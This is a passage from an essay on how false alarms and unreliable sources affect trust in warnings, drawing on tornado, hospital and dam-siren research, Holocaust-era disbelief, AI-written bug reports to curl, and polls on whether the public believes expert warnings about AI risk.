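Readers can't observe how many fakes a source catches, so they have to rely on their beliefs about how careful it is. The model applies equally to a partisan channel that checks nothing, as long as its audience thinks it is careful. News about AI fakes could then send people to that channel for the same reason it sent Germans to the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

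Suppose two people each get half their news from a favourite source and half from a common feed that is right 80 percent of the time. The first person's favourite is right 95 percent of the time and the second's only 60 percent. If both become warier and do what seems prudent, raising their favourite's share to 60 percent, the accuracy of the first person's news rises from 87.5 to 89 percent, while the second person's, which was already lower, falls from 70 to 68 percent.

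Nobody has tested this with a partisan outlet, though Campante and colleagues plan to study partisanship next. Rasul et al. cite earlier research showing that people sceptical of mainstream news turn to alternative channels. Those channels vary in reliability, so the move could make a person better or worse informed.

Politics strongly affects which sources people trust. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reports that Americans' trust in the media rose from 28 to 33 percent in the year to September 2026. It rose from 8 to 22 percent among Republicans and slipped from 51 to 50 percent among Democrats. AI became much more capable over that year, so if it was eroding trust in the media, something else outweighed it. Having a Republican president isn't enough to explain the rise among Republicans, because Donald Trump was already in office when their trust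 was at 8 percent.

The rise also shows that even very low trust can recover quickly. But if trust can nearly triple within a year for reasons that probably have little to do with accuracy, it is a poor guide to which source to believe.

### Did institutions lose trust by themselves?

AI may be only a small part of the problem. In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that people already had good reason to distrust the institutions that are supposed to tell them what is true. He says nobody can personally check the safety of vaccines, roof joists and anti-lock brakes, which would take "200 PhDs", so people rely on regulators to weigh the evidence in public. Even people who can't judge that evidence can see whether former drug company executives run the drug regulator. Doctorow thinks that companies have captured their regulators, and that scandals such as the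 marketing of the painkiller OxyContin have taught people not to rely on those regulators.

On this view AI is an "opportunistic infection", an illness that takes hold because the patient is already weak. Doctorow argues that a scammer who phones as "your bank" and demands personal details is believable because real banks do that, and that a fake video of a celebrity promoting a cryptocurrency is believable because real celebrities have promoted them.

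The timing supports Doctorow. In the 1970s, between 68 and 72 percent of Americans trusted the media. By 1997 only 53 percent did, long before chatbots could have been the cause. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, reports that average confidence in American institutions has been below 30 percent for five years in a row, starting a few months before ChatGPT's release. Trust in news fell in only 29 of the 48 markets in the latest Digital News Report, although AI tools are available in nearly all of them, so local causes must matter a good deal. In 26 markets where the survey asked, people saw politicians and media owners as strong influences on the news, which would be a reason for distrust even without deepfakes.

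But the timing can't show that the institutions' own failures lowered trust. Political attacks on journalists or a wider choice of channels could also have lowered it over those decades. Institutional failure also can't easily explain the Republican rebound, because American newsrooms probably didn't improve that much in a year, and such an improvement would likely have raised other Americans' trust too.

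Trust in science is a harder case for Doctorow. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) notes that people in wealthy democracies still express fairly high trust in research as a whole, despite the scandals. Distrust is concentrated among some groups and shows in what people do, such as refusing to follow scientific advice. Surveys of trust can therefore mislead in both directions. The German readers said they trusted their newspaper less but read it more, while some people say they trust science but ignore its advice on a particular subject.

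Sobkowicz warns that trust in science could stay high while damage slowly builds, then collapse suddenly, much as metal under constant strain can look sound until it breaks. He says the data are too fragmentary to tell whether science is close to this point. Indicators that could give early warning don't exist yet.

He also describes adversaries who find pockets of distrust and create more doubt there. This is probably where AI persuasion and institutional failure do the most harm together. A campaign against a water regulator needs some real fault to point to, such as an official who used to work for a chemical company. AI makes it easy to find one for every agency and build a convincing case around it, whether or not the official did anything wrong. Residents who judge agencies by their visible conflicts of interest, as Doctorow recommends, would find a reason to distrust all of them, including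 the honest ones.

If Doctorow is mostly right, signed photographs and AI labels won't restore much trust, because fakes were never the main reason people lost it. A water regulator would do better to publish its test results, keep officials away from decisions about their former employers, and admit its mistakes. Residents who distrusted a captured regulator would be showing good judgement, and their distrust would be targeted rather than generalized. Such distrust needn't stop people from heeding a true warning. Doctorow doesn't trust drug companies or their regulators, but he has had every COVID vaccination he could get.

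## Do false alarms make people ignore true warnings?

Doctorow's vaccinations make sense because a warning can be worth heeding even when its source is unreliable. The test is whether

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the warning is true, L is the loss that acting on it would avoid, and C is the trouble of acting. Suppose boiling her water is 1 unit of trouble for a resident and would save her 50 units if the water were contaminated. She should boil it whenever the chance of contamination is above 2 percent, so she should heed a source that is right one time in ten but can ignore one that is right one time in a hundred.

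False alarms lower p, the chance that a warning is true, but often not by enough to justify ignoring the next one. Suppose she has just moved to the town and thinks its warnings could have any reliability from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely. After n false alarms in a row, she should put p at 1/(n + 2). It would take 49 false alarms to bring p below 2 percent, the point at which she should ignore the next warning. If the warnings told her to evacuate, at a cost of 10 instead of 1, that point would rise to 20 percent, and four false alarms would be enough.

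Other people's false alarms can lower p much faster. If 10 of the 100 anonymous warnings she gets each year are true, and AI accounts add 900 false ones, the share that are true falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and she is right to ignore them all.

She could also check before acting. If checking loses her 0.05 units and the delay does no harm, it is worthwhile when at least about one warning in a thousand is true. So she should check warnings from a source that is right one time in a hundred, even though she shouldn't act on them without checking.

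### Cry wolf in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect, which psychologists named after Aesop's fable, is a weaker response to warnings after false alarms. Much of the research builds on Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to the magazine Nautilus, Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible.

Losing credibility isn't the same as being ignored, and a later experiment measured both. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 percent. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather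 and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the results for 354 participants, including a group without advice:

| Computer advised salting when the chance of a freeze reached | Share of its warnings that were false | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people who got the advice made the recommended choices no more often than people who didn't get it. When false alarms were rarest, trust was highest but compliance was lowest. The computer with the fewest false alarms also missed the most freezes, so people had good reason to overrule it.

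Telling people the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms. Among those whose computer used the correct 20 percent threshold, adding the probability cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. The best possible figure was $920, so the probability removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Raising the threshold to 30 percent instead reduced false alarms but made no detectable difference. But false alarms were common in every group, so the experiment can't show what happens when a reliable source becomes unreliable.

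Missed dangers also reduce trust, but they can make people more careful. In an experiment described in Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues gave people forecasts for ten simulated seasons and let them pay for protection against extreme weather. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, with or without a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

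### Three in four tornado warnings are false

American tornado warnings are a good test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the true ones can save lives. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a similar tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

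Those figures suggest that false alarms lead to more deaths, but they come from counts of the dead and injured, which don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). When a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower.

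People hardly noticed the false alarms that seemed to be affecting them. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most areas more than half of warnings were false. People's estimates of how common false alarms were didn't predict whether they acted. If false alarms didn't affect people's behavior by changing their opinion of the warnings, something else about those counties may explain the result. Only 11 percent of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution.

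A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and didn't find the effect. The actual false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged almost 90 percent, but respondents guessed 39 percent on average. The actual ratio didn't predict whether they had taken action after a warning. The estimates are consistent with at most about a 6 percent fall in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the ratio, so an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found is unlikely.

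People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Someone who follows the weather closely will probably notice more false alarms and also take more precautions, so this correlation doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent said they would second-guess them. Many evidently expected to do some of both. People reported much more relief than anger after false alarms. But these answers about future warnings are people's predictions of their own behaviour. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) also relied on stated intentions and found the opposite. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, it found that both false alarms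 and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

On balance, false alarms probably do make people somewhat less likely to shelter, but the evidence doesn't show people ignoring warnings altogether, as the villagers do in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf." The decision rule may explain why, since going to an inside room for half an hour is a small inconvenience, and a one-in-four chance that the warning is true easily justifies it.

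### Alarms that no one could answer

Hospital monitors sound so many alarms that nurses have to ignore some. In 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. If a nurse spent two minutes on each, a single bed would take more than six hours a day. The researchers also examined more than 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89 percent were false.

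Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms can cause "alarm fatigue" among nurses and raise the risk of accidents and death. This is partly the cry-wolf effect, in which nurses learn that most alarms are false. But there are also too many alarms to answer, even for a nurse who believed every one. More reliable monitors would help with both problems, but telling nurses to be more vigilant wouldn't help with either.

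Much rarer false alarms can also have a strong effect if acting on them is disruptive. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave through it. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

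Her caution may be reasonable, because dams hardly ever fail. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 each year and there are two false alarms a year, only about one alarm in 20,000 is true. If leaving takes a morning and staying during a real failure would kill her, she should leave only if she values her life at more than 20,000 mornings, or about 55 years' worth. Checking quickly is better than leaving or staying, as long as she still has time to escape, since she would have an hour or less.

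Warning fatigue doesn't always build up with each warning. In Brenda Mackie's research on Australian bushfires, summarized in Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, warning fatigue made people pay less attention to warnings. But it was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined, perhaps because people take warnings more seriously once there is smoke in the air.

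### Atrocity stories and the Holocaust

In all these cases, the same system issued both the false alarms and the true warnings. The best-known case where one group's falsehoods may have discredited another's true warnings is the disbelief that met early reports of the Holocaust.

During the First World War, British newspapers and officials spread stories of German atrocities. Many were true. German troops killed more than 6,000 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914. Others were false, including a notorious 1917 report that the Germans were boiling down their own dead for fat. In 1925 the British foreign secretary accepted Germany's denial of that story. Between the wars, many people came to regard atrocity stories in general as propaganda, including the true ones about Belgium.

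Reports of the mass murder of Jews reached London and Washington in 1942, mostly from the Polish underground and Jewish organizations, which had no part in the earlier propaganda. Some officials explicitly connected the reports with that propaganda. In August 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that the reports of gas chambers reminded him of the false story about soldiers' corpses. Britain and the United States then removed a reference to gas chambers from a joint declaration on German crimes in Poland, citing insufficient evidence.

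Historians broadly accept that the earlier propaganda contributed to the disbelief. Deborah Lipstadt, who studied the American press in *Beyond Belief*, and Walter Laqueur, who traced how the news spread in *The Terrible Secret*, both discuss it. But they and others also give causes that had nothing to do with it:

- The crime was without precedent. When the Polish courier Jan Karski described what he had seen to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court, Frankfurter said that he wasn't calling Karski a liar but was unable to believe him.
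- Many officials were prejudiced. Cavendish-Bentinck also wrote that Poles, and Jews even more, exaggerated atrocities to stir up the British. In 1941 Britain's Ministry of Information had advised that propaganda about Nazi cruelty should concern "indisputably innocent" people, and not Jews.
- Newspapers often printed the reports briefly on inside pages, which suggested to readers that the editors had doubts.
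- Germany hid the killing, and nobody in London could inspect a camp in occupied Poland.

Many Jews in occupied Europe also disbelieved the first reports, which British propaganda can hardly explain. Some remembered German soldiers of the previous war as fairly decent occupiers. Disbelief was also far from total. In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews. The following month, Gallup asked Americans about reports that two million Jews had been killed. 47 percent said the reports were true, 29 percent called them a rumour and the rest had no opinion. By November 1944, 76 percent believed that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps.

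The earlier falsehoods therefore probably contributed to the disbelief without being its main cause. The case still matters because the doubt spread from one group of sources to another and lasted a quarter of a century, while the doubt that Hoes and colleagues produced in their experiments was gone within a week. The doubt in this case was also limited to one subject, since people who dismissed atrocity stories still believed the news about battles and rationing. It may also have given officials a respectable reason for not believing people they already distrusted.

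Few people could have done much about the reports even if they had believed them, so it is hard to tell whether disbelief caused their inaction. Some who believed the reports lacked the means to help, and others, including governments, put winning the war first.

### AI-written reports of security flaws

Maintainers of open-source software receive warnings from strangers every week, and they can check whether each one is true. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. Language models then made it easy to write expert-looking reports of flaws that didn't exist.

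Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20 percent of that year's reports were "AI slop." About 5 percent of all that year's reports described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to several hours.

If a report takes three people an hour each, the team spends 20 hours of work for each real flaw when 15 percent of reports are true, and 60 hours when 5 percent are. A serious flaw in a program on billions of devices could easily do enough damage to justify that work, so under the decision rule the team should keep reading. It did, but volunteers have limited time, and Stenberg said the worthless reports hurt their morale as well as taking up their hours.

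The maintainers tried to deter bad reports. They began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and they banned people who sent slop. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying rewards, hoping to remove the incentive to send worthless reports. Honest researchers therefore lost their rewards because of other people's false alarms, although the team still read their reports.

By then AI had also begun to find real faults. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The maintainers had spent months complaining about AI reports, but they accepted these because they could see the faults in the code. In spring 2026 Stenberg said the slop had given way to a flood of mostly good reports, which took hours of his day.

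The curl team became more suspicious of AI-written reports but could still recognize a good one. It could test each claim within hours, which officials reading about Poland in 1942 could not do. Good reports later became a problem because there were so many, not because the team distrusted them.

### What lets a warning survive

People can judge an identifiable sender by her own record. In the example of the 1,000 anonymous warnings, only 1 percent are true, but a water regulator who is right one time in ten is still worth heeding if residents can tell that a notice comes from her. Massachusetts applied this idea when it labelled its contact tracers' calls. But being identifiable doesn't help a sender whose audience is prejudiced against her. British officials knew which reports came from Jewish organizations and discounted them partly for that reason.

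A separate channel helps only if authorities reserve it for real dangers. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones in the system's first decade, and people can opt out of many kinds of alert. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who gets too many alerts about missing people might turn alerts off and then miss one about a tornado. Warnings that cover too wide an area can do similar harm. After the Texas floods of July 2025, The Independent reported an expert's view that people who receive several alerts without seeing any danger may assume they are false alarms. This could plausibly have happened in Texas, where the local weather office had issued more than a dozen flash flood warnings in the previous two months, but that number doesn't show that anyone ignored the final warning because of the earlier ones.

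People also want to check warnings, so the sender should make checking quick. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55 percent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning. When Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile in 2018, it took 38 minutes to send a correction. Meanwhile, people called relatives, asked neighbours and listened for air raid sirens. Those who looked online usually learned sooner that there was no missile. If AI accounts filled online discussions with false confirmations and denials, checking would take longer and leave people less sure of the answer. A town could instead give residents one number to call, or publish the laboratory's results with the warning.

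Stating the probability of a loss can also make people less likely to ignore warnings after false alarms. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students decided 100 times whether to pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens and the computer recommended it only when the chance of a loss was above 75 percent, so about seven in eight of its warnings were right. Students who got only the recommendation followed these warnings 62 percent of the time. Students who saw the probability instead paid for protection in 88 percent of the same situations. Wrong forecasts reduced later compliance in both groups, but more among students who saw only recommendations.

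A plain recommendation sounds certain, so people may take a false alarm as proof that the forecaster was wrong, whereas someone told there is an 80 percent chance expects one false alarm in five. In a follow-up, Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining how the computer arrived at its recommendations could replace giving the probability. But in the road-salting experiments, probabilities helped less when the chance of a freeze was around 20 percent, close to the point where salting becomes worth the cost. A scientist who gives a 5 percent chance of disaster should therefore also say what precautions would cost and what they would save, because many people will hear 5 percent as "it won't happen".

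People need to know why a false alarm happened. Trainor and colleagues point out that the United States has no official system for telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why. When they asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, but 35 percent described a warning given without good reason, and a few of that second group suspected lies. Without an official explanation, people have to decide for themselves which kind of false alarm they experienced.

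Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) wrote *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* after hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated ahead of a storm swell that did little damage, and commentators asked whether the authorities had overreacted. They recommend public reviews after each emergency and say false alarms generally don't reduce people's response as long as the basis for the warning is well understood. The tornado research is too mixed to support such a confident claim. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) is more guarded. It advises agencies to be transparent because that can reduce scepticism, but adds that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time.

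A public record also gives people the number they need for the decision rule, which is how often past warnings were right. Suppose the water regulator publishes her last 100 boil notices, and laboratory tests confirmed contamination in 10 of them. A newspaper could fairly report that she was wrong 90 percent of the time. But for a resident who considers drinking contaminated water 50 times as bad as having to boil it, boiling is worthwhile if more than 2 percent of notices are right, and the regulator's record is five times that.

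## Would expert warnings about AI risk be believed?

An expert who warns that AI could escape human control and kill everyone can't show a track record the way a water regulator can, by publishing her last 100 notices and letting residents count how many were right. The disaster hasn't happened and may never happen, so the warning rests mostly on argument, and many of the people giving it work for companies that sell AI. If AI persuasion were making the public distrust experts, these warnings should be among the first that people stop believing.

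### Most Americans are already worried

The public hasn't dismissed expert warnings about AI risk so far. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from a Politico poll that same month.

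Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes the Politico poll as a sign that the public believes what AI leaders say about the danger. But 74 percent of the people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently believe the warnings without trusting the best-known people who give them. They may have heard about the danger from someone else or worked it out by watching chatbots improve. Distrust could even make the warnings more believable, since someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has more reason to fear what they build.

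The public doesn't accept all of the experts' warnings, though. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Concern about AI hasn't fallen as AI content has spread. Pew Research Center asks Americans every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2022, 37 and 38 percent said it did. This rose to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent through the latest survey in June 2026. This is only weak evidence against generalized distrust. AI became more capable over those years and the warnings grew louder, which could have hidden a growing reluctance to believe them. The question also doesn't separate worries about extinction from worries about jobs.

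YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Distrust of all messages should have affected both groups. The split looks more like the political lean that Pfänder and Altay found in judgements of news, especially as President Trump has called talk of such risks a "HOAX". Even so, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that majorities of both Republicans (54 percent) and Democrats (76 percent) think AI is developing too quickly.

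People also distinguish between messengers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, compared with 33 percent for a new federal agency and 21 percent for AI companies. Only 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. Trusting experts to regulate AI isn't the same as believing their warnings, but a public that distrusted everyone would be unlikely to prefer them by so much.

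### Why worried people carry on as before

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) examines how believing that AI may destroy humanity affects people. People read warnings of extinction and still use chatbots for everyday tasks such as drafting emails. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

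People who keep using chatbots may still believe the warning. The decision rule for warnings depends on the loss that acting would avoid, and one person who gives up chatbots avoids almost none of it. Supporting regulation makes more sense, because it requires very little of a citizen and could work if enough people do it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

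Agreeing with a pollster commits people to nothing, however, so their priorities are a better test. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026. Inflation and the cost of living were in the top five for 61 percent.

### What hearing the argument does

Hearing about the risk does seem to affect people's concerns. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people exposed to accounts of AI as an existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's current harms.

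Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a common objection when she told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. The second half of Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that ordinary people can worry about both. It can't show whether governments and funders can, and Shoker's complaint is largely about what companies and governments choose to discuss.

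*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

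These people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The experts may have noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. They may also have known the arguments already, and so had no reason to change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result for AI experts who were given articles about safety to read. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. So arguments seem to work best on the people least able to check them, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that true claims are more persuasive than false ones.

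### Are the warnings marketing?

The communication professor Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise AI whether or not anyone intends them to. A product that could wipe out civilization also seems able to handle routine tasks like email, and companies about to sell shares need investors to believe in its power. He accepts that the risk may also be real. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators thought the companies also had a political motive, which was to win public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight.

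Scott Alexander had earlier advised most people not to act on arguments they can't judge, and his reply to the charge that AI risk warnings are marketing doesn't ask readers to judge the argument for AI risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) looks at who is worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Some people have also risked large sums to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

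That is strong evidence against a plot, but Serazio's argument doesn't require one, because a sincere warning can still sell the product. That doesn't make the warning false, though. A listener should judge it by whether the speaker would have said the same thing if there were no danger.

Suppose company leaders would warn that AI is dangerous in 90 percent of the cases where it is and 80 percent of the cases where it isn't, because fear helps sales. A listener who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous should raise his estimate to only about 11 percent after hearing them. If a researcher with nothing to sell would give the same warning in 60 percent of the dangerous cases and 20 percent of the others, her warning should raise his estimate from 10 to 25 percent. On these invented numbers, the suspicion that warnings are marketing is a good reason to discount what company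 leaders say, but not what everybody else says.

Sceptics can also question the independent witnesses. People who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to study it, so a survey of AI researchers probably includes many who held that view from the start. A company with thousands of employees may well have someone alarmed enough to resign even if the danger is imaginary. Giving up millions is good evidence that someone is sincere, but people can sincerely hold unfounded beliefs.

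Experts with a financial interest in AI don't all warn about its risks. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the best-known experts who do, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction created the boom in AI investment. It suggests that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that the investment then made people worry about the risk.

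### When believers attack the messenger

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also warns of catastrophic risks, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

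The signers include Max Tegmark, who chairs a group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement about Anthropic bears on whether the company is a reliable messenger, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, since they disagree on that. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports more specific charges that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills. An Anthropic spokesperson had told the Associated Press in September that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Some signers have interests of their own, since at least one runs another AI company.

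If a company acts as though its warning were exaggerated, its leaders may not fully believe it. They may also believe it and race anyway because they expect less careful rivals to build the same thing. The statement can't settle which is true, but it shows that prominent people can take the danger seriously while distrusting a company that warns about it, as much of the public seems to.

Neither warning deterred investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. But this doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warnings, because an investor could believe that AI might end the world and still expect to make money before then.

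### Arguing about something nobody has seen

Even an honest expert has to rely on a long argument that most people can't check, and AI can write an equally fluent rebuttal. An undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, is therefore strongest here. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a warning of even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves a hearing. It criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to today's risks, and asks why people shouldn't care about both.

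How strongly people need to believe a warning before acting on it depends on the proposed action. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, independent testing of AI systems a loss of 10, and a long halt to development a loss of 1,000. If either measure would prevent the catastrophe, testing is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, and a halt is worthwhile when it is above 10 percent. If testing would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 percent.

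Disagreement among experts therefore matters less than it seems. An expert who puts the chance at 2 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should both want the tests, though only the second should want the halt. Safety standards also have more public support than a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported them, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

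This reasoning is incomplete because anyone can claim that an enormous loss is coming. A man who says that a new phone mast will end the human race has also described a loss of 10,000 units. People need other evidence that his warning is more likely to be true than countless others like it. For AI, the alarm of independent researchers is some evidence, and so is their track record, if it is good.

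### What the forecasts show

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in advance, but people who warn about AI have also predicted how fast it would improve. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scored some of the most prominent public predictions. The first three rows below come from Todd and the rest from AI Forecast Ledger.

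| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
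| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90 percent of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public expected AI progress to be much slower than it was, AI experts expected it to be somewhat slower, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. Someone who heard a leader predict something within six months, and expected it in six to 18 months, would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger reports a worse record, with only one of its five settled forecasts coming true. But that sample is very small and was drawn from the most prominent predictions, and a forecast that comes true a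 year late scores the same as one that never does.

The researchers in the first row took part in the same survey that Alexander uses as evidence of expert concern. A sceptic can fairly say that people who were wrong by 28 years about mathematics have no special insight into extinction. I think this is the best case for discounting the warnings, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But the researchers underestimated AI, so correcting for that mistake would make most of the warnings more urgent. And if their 10 percent is a poor estimate, the true figure could be higher or lower.

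AI could improve as quickly as the leaders say and remain under control, so predicting its power still isn't the same as predicting danger. Serazio points out that the open letter calling for a pause warned of profound risks three and a half years ago. Many readers will see that as an earlier false alarm, though it wasn't quite one, since a warning about a future risk isn't wrong just because the disaster hasn't happened yet. Coxon's claim is riskier because it includes a date. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If nothing has happened by 2031, many people will count that against the next warning, even though the claim was only that it could happen.

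### Can warnings about AI defeat themselves?

Many experts who warn about AI say that it will manipulate people. General warnings of this kind, like the explainer video in the Canadian experiment, can make people doubt true information. An expert who gives such a warning could therefore make people less likely to believe the next expert's warning.

The size of this effect depends on how often people hear such warnings and how long the doubt lasts. Suppose each warning lowers belief in true statements by 3 percent for a week. With one warning a month, belief would recover before the next, but one a day would keep it about 19 percent lower, if the effects accumulate.

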